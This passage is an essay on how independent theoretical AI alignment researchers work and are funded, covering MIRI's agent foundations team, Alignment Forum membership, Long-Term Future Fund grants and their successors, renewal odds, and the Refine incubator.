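# Independent researchers in theoretical AI alignment: how the arrangement works and where it fails

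## Who independent alignment theorists are and how they came to work this way

AI alignment is the problem of getting advanced artificial intelligence to do what its builders and users intend. Most alignment research is now experimental. Researchers train or probe existing models and record how they behave. A smaller part is theoretical and relies on argument, definition and proof, usually about systems more capable than any that exist. Since the late 2010s, some theorists have worked without an employer, living on short grants and publishing on a web forum. People in the field call them independent researchers, a term for anyone who does full-time or nearly full-time research without an employer setting the agenda.

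Much of the theory belongs to agent foundations, the branch that studies what agency, goals and rational choice are in mathematical terms. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) describes a typical problem, which he calls the tiling problem: if an AI system can rewrite itself or build a successor, under what conditions will the new version keep the properties that made the old one safe? Copying is easy, but the original has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. That trust has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals, and most of the work consists of finding conditions that justify it. One person can do this with a whiteboard and no computing cluster, which partly explains why people try it alone.

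The motive is still practical. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them. Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), argues that AI engineers lack this ability and that agent foundations tries to supply the missing theory. Gillen also concedes that the work is unlikely to help much if superintelligent AI arrives soon.

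### MIRI, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

For most of its history, agent foundations had one sizeable employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI dated its focus on the subject to 2013. Public discussion took place largely on LessWrong, a website for essays and comments on reasoning and AI, and from 2018 also on the Alignment Forum, a moderated site for alignment research. The LessWrong team runs both sites on the same software and database.

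The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) explains who may post there. At the time, some 50 to 100 members could post and comment directly. Non-members could post on LessWrong, and any forum member or administrator who thought the piece a good fit could promote it to the forum. From August 2021, non-members could also submit to the forum itself. A submission appeared on LessWrong immediately, and moderators accepted or rejected it for the forum within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Non-members whose posts were promoted could reply to comments on them in the forum. Everything posted on the forum also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where non-members could comment.

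Membership of the Alignment Forum was hard to get, even for people who worked on alignment professionally. An offer was likely only after several members had shown enthusiasm for a person's work, because each new member gained the power to promote other people's posts. In 2021 the members were people at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and their collaborators. The FAQ advised people without such connections to start on LessWrong, so a newcomer with no institution had to attract the interest of members who mostly belonged to one. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* complains that the process is not public and probably leaves out people who deserve a place. One of the forum's founders replied that almost all the researchers they had consulted refused to take part in an open forum, since open forums tend to be bad, and that closed membership was nearly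 the whole attraction for these researchers.

### The working life in Wentworth's guide

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) is a much-linked account of what independent research is like when it goes well. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and set his own research agenda. Applying for a grant took him about a day, and he heard back in roughly a month. He published most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and recommended it over every other funder. The LTFF was a main source of small grants to individuals in the field until 2026.

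The one day covers only the form. Before filling it out, applicants have to do the reading, develop a strategy, write a few posts explaining it, and make revisions after people comment. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few different things, and got his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start what they were aiming for would need a few months. He had never been to graduate school, though he thought the work probably required graduate-level technical knowledge.

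The guide is a recruitment piece. Its author enjoyed the job and said so, and he wrote in a year when, by his account, the main funder complained of a shortage of good projects to fund. The $90,000 is one person's income in that year, so readers can infer little from it about what the median grantee earned, or about people who tried the same thing and got nothing.

Wentworth's definition of independence has held up better than his figures. He uses the word primarily to mean self-employment, which leaves researchers to work out for themselves what to do and how to be useful. It usually also means having no template or ready-made agenda, and he tells readers to assume "that you will need to chart your own course". People who learn under an established researcher or work with an alignment organisation may be formally self-employed, but he does not consider them independent in this broader sense.

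### Degrees of independence

Real cases fall between these poles. Wentworth in 2021, alone with an agenda of his own, stands at one end.

Gretta Duleba is self-employed but has a mentor, Wentworth. She ran MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, later left the institute, and has worked full time on technical alignment since January 2026. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026), she writes that her job is to understand Wentworth's research on natural abstractions (roughly, the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts). Mentoring her is a side job for him, and a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. When she wrote this, she had no employer and was waiting to hear about a grant, so her finances resembled those of other independent researchers, but someone else had chosen her research problem.

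Others work on a shared problem in small, loose groups without a common employer. In spring 2025 Demski ran a project with four mentees through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), two of the four became coauthors on a paper he had already drafted, and the weekly meetings continued after the project officially ended.

The last group is very small nonprofits. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a head count of the field, lists three active ones in agent foundations: CORAL with two people, Dovetail Research with five and Orthogonal with one. A founder may be as free as Wentworth was, but anyone the founder hires has an employer.

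The discussion below focuses on researchers who work alone or in loose groups, because nobody has the job of giving them problems, finding them colleagues or checking their results. Mentored researchers are in a similar position on money but not on guidance. Researchers at a nonprofit, even one with only two people, don't count as independent here.

### Why the arrangement arose

There were very few jobs. Of the organisations in the 2025 head count that date from before 2021, only MIRI and CORAL carry the label "agent foundations". The Alignment Research Center, with four people on theory, followed in 2021. By then MIRI was moving away from the subject. According to its strategy update, it shifted in 2017 to a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, which remained its main focus until 2020. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), it began to scale back alignment research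 in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023.

Universities were an uncertain option for alignment theorists. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an account of a new conference journal for alignment, reports that conceptual, mathematically abstract and long-term work still lacks suitable academic journals and conferences, even though alignment work in general now fills sessions at machine-learning conferences. The editors attribute this partly to a welcome change, which is that people can now run experiments on capable models. Academic careers depend on publishing in recognised venues, so theorists whose papers had no obvious venue had little reason to stay.

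Funding for individuals made it possible to leave. Wentworth wrote his guide partly for postgraduates and adjunct professors, and told them that if they could do good technical work, they would probably earn more as independents than they already did. He saw this as a change from earlier years, when the field had drawn mostly on undergraduates who would "work for peanuts".

The forum made a large practical difference to researchers without a university by giving them a free place to publish, with readers from the main organisations and no affiliation required. Its founders had argued that immediate publication and ratings by readers would serve a young field better than journals or conferences could. In its first three years, several hundred researchers published about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments there.

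How much each of these factors mattered is a guess, but the dates fit. The forum opened in 2018 and Wentworth had his first grant a year later, while MIRI was busy with engineering.

### What became of MIRI's theorists

The largest single group to join the independent theorists did so involuntarily. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had come to doubt that such work could produce significant results in the time left, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. MIRI warmly praised the team's work in the newsletter.

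A commenter who was helping the team look for a new legal home wrote beneath the newsletter that the team had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda, and that the most likely first step was an umbrella organization for individual researchers. Another commenter thought this was fine, and that people should agree on a direction only if they wanted to.

Demski, one of the members, described the next two years in his posts. In August 2024 he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding. The decision process at MIRI, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He opened a page for small monthly donations and went back to tiling. In 2025 he released his group's paper and a successor that dropped the assumption that an agent always knows which of its actions will modify it. He also wrote a post for every day of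 November. By January 2026 grants and donations had covered 2025 and 2026, and he was raising money for 2027. Independence was workable for him once the money came, but he already had a long publication record.

It lasted until 2026, when Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, all formerly of MIRI, joined Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new agent foundations team at Resolution. People from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus had just started Resolution, a large nonprofit first called Sequent. The team plans to continue in the spirit of its MIRI predecessor and to recruit experienced researchers first, then interns and junior staff. Gillen says that one reason for joining was the hope of using AI to speed up the research, and adds that being a member does not mean endorsing everything else Resolution does.

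The employers open to theoretical alignment researchers have changed greatly since 2021. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Nothing on that scale was open to an agent foundations researcher in 2021. According to Duleba, MIRI never entirely gave up technical alignment research, but it is now a small part of the institute's work.

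### How many there are

Nobody seems to know how many independent alignment theorists there are, and the available counts are rough, especially for independents. The 2025 analysis estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. Its author went through a list of organisations, looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and then made what the author calls an intuitive guess at each number. (The text gives a technical total of 629 with closed organisations included, but the table adds up to 645.) This method will mostly miss people who don't belong to an organisation, and the analysis has no line for independents. Two researchers, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, each have their own row, but Demski, who was funded by grants and donations in 2025, does not.

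The same author's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), comes closer. It estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers and classed about 80 of them as "Other". The author got the 80 by looking up everyone who had published on the Alignment Forum in roughly the previous six months, after a reader pointed out that most of the forum's top authors worked at organisations already on the list. "Other" includes academics and participants in training programmes as well as independents. Even if all 80 had been independent, they would have made up just over a quarter of the field, so the true share must have been well below that, unless many independents never posted on the forum. Another reader noticed that AI Watch, the database behind an earlier and widely quoted figure of 300, did not include Wentworth.

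The numbers for theorists are smaller still. The three active agent foundations nonprofits in the 2025 table employ eight of its roughly 600 people. The first ILIAD conference, whose proceedings are meant for work that journals don't take, drew about 120 people in 2024, many of whom presumably had employers. These figures are consistent with anywhere from a dozen to a few dozen independent theorists.

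## How short grants pay for the work

An independent theorist has no salary, so they have to persuade somebody to fund the work, then persuade them again a few months later. From 2017 to 2026 the funder was often the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was one of several funds at EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity built around finding where money and careers do the most good. To judge applications, the LTFF relied largely on part-time managers whose main jobs were elsewhere in the field, such as safety research or running organisations.

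### Three ways to convince a fund manager

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth passes on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers. People who got a grant for alignment research usually had one of three things: an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real research strategy, a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding and strategy. Posts and comments on LessWrong were the standard example of such writing. Wentworth knew some of the people who made the decisions, but he warns that his advice is speculative and that nobody at the fund has endorsed it.

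This route is open to people without a doctorate or a host university, but it is easier for those the community already knows.

Wentworth says written applications rarely succeed, although they seem like the most open route because anyone can submit one. Habryka wished that applicants would write as if they were emailing him their plan, but many sent something closer to an academic grant proposal. To write that email well, an applicant has to know what the reader already believes and which strategies people have tried and dropped. Someone who has read LessWrong for years knows this, but a good mathematician from outside the field probably doesn't. Wentworth tests an application with two questions from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guesses that a large majority of people who can answer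 both clearly get funded, but the answers have to be clear to a reader who holds the field's view of what matters.

A reference has to come from someone who knows the applicant. Wentworth says that writing many posts eventually brings social connections, but that this takes quite a while, especially for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

That leaves public writing, which he expects to be the main path for newcomers. It costs unpaid months, and it works only if the right people read it. Many experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, partly because there are too many to read. (Wentworth's remedy is to message them and ask for comments.)

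The common difficulty is legibility, meaning how easily an outsider can see that a person or project is good. A fund manager can't check whether a theoretical agenda will prove useful in ten years, and so looks for signs that the person is capable. A strong theorist who writes obscurely and knows nobody looks much the same as a weak one. Relying on trusted acquaintances is a sensible response, and some funders have been open about it. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier scheme run by Habryka's organisation, explains that the organisers picked evaluators for their reasoning ability and also for their networks, including whether they knew applicants and referees. This method disadvantages good people whom no evaluator has met.

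### What the fund paid

Between 2017 and its closure, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. These include grants to organisations and fund much work other than theory.

The Long-Term Future Fund grew quickly in the middle of this period. It spent $1.4 million in all of 2020. Its *May 2021* (2021) report lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795 since the previous November, about $61,000 each. The payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million, about $37,000 each. In those sixteen months, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% of those that passed a quick first screening. The median response time was 29 days, which matches Wentworth's "about a month".

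The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report lists a $50,000 grant to Wentworth for his alignment research among the most exciting of the round. At the $90,000 a year he expected to earn in 2021, that sum would last less than seven months, and the fund's average grant from 2022 and early 2023 would last about five. How long the average grant would last someone new and unproven would depend on their background, since a common rule of thumb at the fund was to offer such people roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry. The public record for 2022 and early 2023 is incomplete because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million between them, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Many of these were individuals with small grants.

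Conditions changed soon after Wentworth wrote that the main funder was short of good projects. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Money for long-term causes shrank at the end of 2022, and the LTFF raised its bar. Its managers estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, having spent about that much each month in the spring. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the higher bar. One person who applied in April reported sending two emails over four months without a reply, and the fund apologised. A fair number of applicants could have waited this long even with a median wait of 29 days, and long waits matter much more than the median to someone living on savings.

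### Why it closed

The LTFF's closure became public on 11 August 2026, the same day its successor launched, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The fund's head, Caleb Parikh, gave his personal view of the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. When the LTFF started, few others funded AI safety, but by 2026 several funders had set up programmes that made many grants a year. The LTFF's managers also had other work they thought more valuable. Finally, processing many small grants requires full-time staff, and Parikh thought full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own because they spend so little time building organisations or doing technical work.

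Parikh also described legal friction that affects independent researchers. Many of the grants he was most excited about created the most legal risk for CEA, starting with grants to individuals. A charity can rely on the recipient's legal status when it pays another charity, but when it pays a person, it has to establish that the work itself is charitable. Such grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh noticed that he was limiting what he considered to what CEA could comfortably handle. He thought this tradeoff was reasonable for CEA but didn't want to make it himself. The successor still accepts individuals, and he understood that EA Funds was working to reduce the friction.

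Parikh chose not to pass the name on to a new team, reasoning that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. From an applicant's side, this is probably right. A theorist who had spent years becoming known to the LTFF's managers had built a reputation with a few individuals, and it may not carry over to the different people employed by the new fund at the same address.

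About $3.7 million remained. Parikh planned to give roughly a quarter to the successor and the rest to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through a platform that Habryka had just launched.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin and started with about $1 million. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000 and individuals can apply at any time. The stated terms are close to what the LTFF offered.

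Someone who wants to work alone on a hard problem for two years is eligible, but the fund's case to its donors rests mainly on people starting organisations. The fund expects a great deal of money from AI fortunes to reach philanthropy soon, and its founders argue that the field has too few organisations able to spend it. They see plenty of courses and fellowships for developing people, but far fewer ways to start the organisations that would employ them. The fund's starting money would pay for only about two dozen grants of the LTFF's average size, so a lot depends on fundraising.

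It is too early to judge the fund by results. At launch, it declined to promise response times and said its first quarterly report would appear before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the fund, according to its donor guide *Effective Altruism Funds*.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

The larger replacement is Lightcone Commons, a platform for distributing grants run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that also runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected funders to give out $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The provisional list included $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on condition that others matched it. It also included about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and about $2 million of the LTFF's leftover money. The platform also took over recent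 applications to the LTFF when the applicants had agreed to share them.

According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page, applicants must describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and the logistical details. They can edit their answers after submitting. Individuals are eligible, and if their work counts as charitable, the platform offers fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives the money and takes on the legal responsibility for them. Fiscal sponsorship addresses much of the difficulty that Parikh described, at least for applicants in most countries. Habryka warned that sending grants to Russia or India is nearly impossible. A reader in India suggested paying researchers there under service contracts instead, and Habryka said he would look into it.

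The method for dividing the money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's earlier vehicle, which calls it the S-Process. Evaluators, whom the platform recruits or funders bring, each list the order in which they would spend the money if it were all theirs. An evaluator might fund one project until another dollar would do more good at a second, then fund both together, and continue this way down the list. Funders write the same kind of list, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might send money through one evaluator's list until those recommendations stop looking better than a second evaluator's, then split the money between the two.

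When several funders want to pay for the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million would give a theorist up to $40,000, and a funder with $5 million would give up to $70,000. They share the first $40,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $26,700 and the smaller about $13,300. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $30,000 alone, and the theorist gets $70,000. The total is the most that any one funder would give, provided that funder's money lasts that far down the list, and no funder can veto a grant.

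This design suits theoretical work because an agenda that baffles most evaluators can still get funded if one evaluator with money to allocate understands it. However, that evaluator may not read the application. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, signed up as an evaluator for the first round of Lightcone Commons. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications and that its organisers expected each evaluator to put in 30 hours, an average of at most nine minutes per application. He put in more, sometimes several times more in past rounds, and still felt rushed. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications, and Mowshowitz planned to skip anything beyond his core interests by default. This leaves more time for each remaining application, but it may also mean that nobody reads an application about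 unusual mathematics.

The evaluators also have less financial incentive to assess small grants. They earn 2% of the money given on their recommendation, which is $800 for a $40,000 grant and $40,000 for a $2 million grant, regardless of how many hours each takes to assess.

The first-round evaluators include Habryka and Parikh, so applicants who had a good reputation with the old fund keep some of that advantage. They also include Soares and Yudkowsky, whose doubts led to the departure of MIRI's Agent Foundations team. A new applicant in agent foundations would want to know about those doubts, although Soares and Yudkowsky may still rank individual theorists highly and are two of several evaluators.

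By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had finished its first round and published a report on the grants on its website. The next round should finish in January 2027. When a reader calculated that applicants could wait two to five months for an answer, Habryka replied that after the first round the average wait would settle near two months, and that he hoped to cut it to two to three weeks by running monthly rounds from early 2027. Some applicants can get money sooner from "direct grantors", people to whom a funder has given a budget to spend at their own discretion. Manifund, a separate funding website, has a similar system, with people it calls regrantors.

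One weakness of the new system is that its largest donors may all get poorer at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to the price of AI companies, as the newer donors from those companies obviously are. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of a 10% chance that the leading labs' value or revenue would fall by about 80% within two years, and personally would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding might matter less if that happened, though this would be little help to a researcher halfway through a six-month grant.

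### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a theorist gets a six-month grant, and the decision on the next one takes one to two months. To be sure of avoiding a gap in pay, they have to apply after four months, and the renewal application can only describe the work they have done by then. Through Lightcone Commons, where a decision takes two months and payment up to another month, they would have to apply after about three.

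Suppose also that each renewal application has an 80% chance of success. Three unbroken years take six grants of six months, the first grant plus five renewals, and the chance of getting all five renewals is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With one-year grants, the theorist needs only two renewals, and the chance of getting both is 0.8², or 64%.

| Chance of each renewal | Three unbroken years on six-month grants | Three unbroken years on one-year grants |
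|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 49% |
| 80% | 33% | 64% |
| 90% | 59% | 81% |

These are illustrations, and the 80% isn't a measured rate. The LTFF's overall acceptance rate of 37.4% is a poor guide to renewals, because it includes first-time applicants, some of whom had no real plan, and renewals were presumably accepted more often.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same chance of renewal. Suppose half the theorists in a group have a 95% chance at each renewal and half have 65%. The average is still 80%, but now about 44% of the group get through three years of six-month grants without a gap: 77% of the well-regarded half and 12% of the others. For the well-regarded half, this is nearly a steady job. Most of the others will have a gap in funding, and they are likely to be the lesser-known researchers, whatever the quality of their work.

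Renewals can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. When the LTFF raised its bar in late 2022, a theorist whose first grant had barely cleared the old one could have done everything promised and still been refused. People who lose a renewal can continue their research by living on savings, trying another funder, or collecting small monthly donations, as Demski did in 2024.

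Longer grants would ease all of this, especially if they funded a person rather than a project. Funders object that a three-year grant to someone unproven ties up money that could have given six people a first try.

### What the terms reward

A theorist who has to show results after four months has a reason to choose a problem that will produce them in that time. The result could be a new definition with a few worked examples, a critique of someone else's proposal, or a small theorem. Progress on the tiling problem can't be scheduled this way. A researcher may spend a whole grant learning that a promising definition fails, which is useful to know but hard to present as success.

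There are two reasons to think this pressure is limited. First, theorists can publish partial thoughts at any stage, and Wentworth treats explaining one's intuitions and strategy as a central part of the job in a field without shared foundations. A good explanation can therefore support a renewal before there is a theorem. Second, Wentworth says the LTFF wanted applicants to say what the most important problems were and how they would solve them, which doesn't sound like a demand for modest projects. The pressure is probably weaker on a first application, when the funder has only a plan to judge, than on a renewal, when the funder can ask what came of it.

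Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wishes that the typical safety researcher took on much more ambitious problems, and says that the incentives of both jobs and funding discourage this. If he is right, a theorist wouldn't escape the pressure by taking a job. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that he couldn't judge the claim without knowing which ambitious directions Braun had in mind. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but he thought that ambition had made research worse in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain the inner workings of trained models. The exchange gives two people's views of the incentives, and doesn't establish how often theorists have dropped long problems to get a grant renewed.

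The funders have a good answer to part of the complaint. EA Funds describes its new fund as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", and the LTFF took much the same approach. This is hits-based giving, in which a fund backs many projects that will probably yield little for the sake of a few large successes. Small grants let it take more chances on people without a record. Parikh wanted to preserve the LTFF's role as a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction. Wentworth, who had no graduate degree when the LTFF began to fund him, is a good example of who this can help.

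This is a strong argument for making the first grant small, but a weaker one for the second and third. A fund can tolerate failures across its portfolio and still turn down each person who has nothing to show after four months, and work on a long theoretical problem will often look like failure at that point. The Transformative AI Fund argues for fast decisions on the grounds that applicants who can't get money in time may settle for a doctorate or a secure job. A theorist waiting to hear about a renewal can make the same choice, and may have less in savings than the first time.

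## Choosing a problem without an employer: originality and speed

A theorist with a grant has to choose their own problem. Wentworth considers this a large advantage. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he argues that alignment suits independent researchers unusually well because it is preparadigmatic, meaning its researchers have no agreed framework, methods or standards of success.

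### The case for working outside institutions

The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and Wentworth quotes Kuhn's account of optics before Newton. Each writer on light had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and could choose his experiments fairly freely because no standard set existed. These writers often argued with rival schools as much as they dealt with nature. Wentworth thinks alignment is in the same condition because it concerns a problem that mostly hasn't happened yet, in technology that mostly doesn't exist.

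He argues that nobody has the right framework, so finding one is a central part of the job. Organisations and senior researchers, he says, have committed to strategies based on existing frameworks, and the people who work for them carry out those strategies. He concludes that a new framework is more likely to come from someone without such a commitment.

Some theorists still support the claim about the field. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt, a researcher who has spent about a decade on the problem, tells newcomers that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution, and that they can't read up on the problems because no adequate list of them exists.

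The claim about institutions is only partly true. MIRI moved its main effort to engineering in 2017 and let its theorists go in 2024, which is the kind of change Wentworth has in mind. But agent foundations also developed at MIRI, when hardly anyone else would fund it, so an institution can commit its staff to an unfashionable framework as easily as to a fashionable one.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption Wentworth doesn't state, that independents choose differently from one another. Suppose 30 theorists each pick one of 30 directions at random. They will cover about 19 on average, because some will pick the same one. If each theorist instead has a 50% chance of picking the same obvious direction, and otherwise picks at random from the other 29, they will cover about 13. If the chance is 80%, they will cover about six. A research director with 30 staff who wanted variety could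 cover all 30 by assigning one person to each.

Wentworth quotes a remark by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who look for an untried direction end up choosing the most obvious one, which everybody has already tried. tsvibt describes a similar pattern among newcomers who want to question the field's assumptions. They often start by asking what alignment means, or what an AI should be aligned to. These are real questions, but people tend to choose them because the assumptions behind them are the easiest to question, and starting there lets them avoid learning what earlier researchers found.

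As a remedy, Wentworth suggests that researchers use whatever combination of knowledge they have that others in the field lack. He calls this using one's Pareto frontier, a term from economics for the set of options that no other option beats on every count. Someone who isn't the best biologist or the best economist in the field may still know more biology than any of its economists. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he mentions evolutionary biology and user interface design as other rich sources. He also warns that someone whose background is programming, some machine learning and the usual blogs shouldn't be surprised if their new idea already exists.

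This is sensible advice, but it changes the argument. On this account, originality comes from an unusual education, and independence only lets a person use it. A fund that wanted new frameworks would then look for applicants with rare backgrounds, and might do better to pay a linguist, employed or not, than another programmer.

### Refine, an attempt to produce original researchers

Shimi tested something close to this in 2022 with Refine, a three-month incubator he ran at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. The LTFF paid for it. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the reasoning. Almost every programme for new theorists relied on mentoring by established ones. Mentors pass on their way of seeing the problem along with their knowledge, so their students find it hard to explore a very different approach later. People who started alone avoided this but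 got almost no feedback. At Refine, Shimi was supposed to give feedback as a generalist, criticising ideas without steering people towards an agenda of his own.

The five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas, discussed their assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and either developed each idea further or wrote it up and dropped it.

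Refine aimed to create more researchers with their own radically different agendas, and Shimi named Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes as models. That November, in *What I Learned Running Refine*, he scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more training before working directly on alignment.

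By other measures, the programme went well. The five participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend Refine. Several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

Shimi blamed himself for not designing the programme tightly enough around its aim. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought selection could have been stricter, because anyone starting original work right after the programme needed to want to do so immediately, cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independence, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these overall, but each needed to improve in at least one.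 He also found the weeks themselves too loosely structured, and wished he had begun with a quick tour of the whole field and exercises in finding holes in people's models of alignment.

He had also come to doubt Refine's aim of creating researchers who might one day find the right approach, because it left the hard question to somebody else and he preferred to work on it directly. Refine never had a second cohort.

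Another researcher who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought his measure too harsh, arguing that even a well-run programme should expect very few genuinely new directions and that success would usually mean a variation on an existing approach. They also agreed with a suggestion that three months was clearly too short. That seems right, given that Wentworth took about a year after leaving his job to settle on alignment at all.

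Refine's result also allows a more generous reading. Even if a programme like it turned one participant in five into an original theorist, which would be a very high rate, a cohort of five would produce none about a third of the time. Zero out of five is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%. The more useful finding is that a programme created to find unusual people, whose organiser had thought hard about why the field's ideas were so similar, still drew its applicants from the same few websites. Independents who read those websites and apply to the same funds start with much the same disadvantage.

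### Does the forum have its own fashions?

Independent theorists don't have to follow an employer's preferences, but they need readers and grants, and both come from a small community. For example, the dialogue *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* began when Habryka was assessing Wentworth's application to the Long-Term Future Fund for more work on natural abstractions. He suggested holding the discussion publicly on LessWrong so that others could learn about the research. This was probably useful, but Habryka, who liked much of Wentworth's earlier work, was both judging the grant and running the site that published the work.

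tsvibt thinks the resulting pressure favours the wrong problems. The most important questions tend to be hard for outsiders to recognise as important, so people who work on them get less funding and mentorship and fewer collaborators. He advises researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping that an idea is good because it will bring them recognition or money. He offers all this as advice, expressly without evidence, though his complaint fits the account of legibility that Wentworth gives from the other side.

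Wentworth's impression was that funders cared more about whether research had a plausible path to usefulness than about whether it agreed with any side in the field's disputes. The LTFF's grants also suggest that it did not want to support only its own views. It paid for Refine, which was meant to widen the range of approaches, and it funded a fellowship in agent foundations that led to *Abstractions are not Natural*, an attack on the central idea of one of the fund's best-known grantees.

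But the fellowship also illustrates the problem. After essentially finishing the critique, its author learned that an earlier post had raised many similar objections to the same idea. The forum's readers seem quite tolerant of different answers, but they influence which questions people think of asking. Nobody seems to have measured whether independent researchers' topics are more varied than those of employed theorists.

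### Research on team size

Some evidence from outside the field appears to favour people who work alone. In February 2019, the journal Nature published a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 by Wu, Wang and Evans, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They measured whether a work displaced what came before it or built on it. For a given paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite it together with at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The disruption index is

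D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The disruption index, D, runs from −1 to 1. If eight later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and ten cite only its references, D is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. A high score means that readers have stopped going back to the older work.

An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Some of this could arise because different people or subjects suit different team sizes, so Wu and colleagues compared what the same person published in smaller and larger groups, and controlled for the content of the articles.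 Nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

Since then, other researchers have disputed both the size and the direction of the effect. Papers cite more references than they used to, and teams have grown over the same decades, so a drop in the index can reflect changing citation habits. Petersen and colleagues controlled for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) and found that disruption rose very slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was 0.09 of a standard deviation, which they described as at the level of noise.

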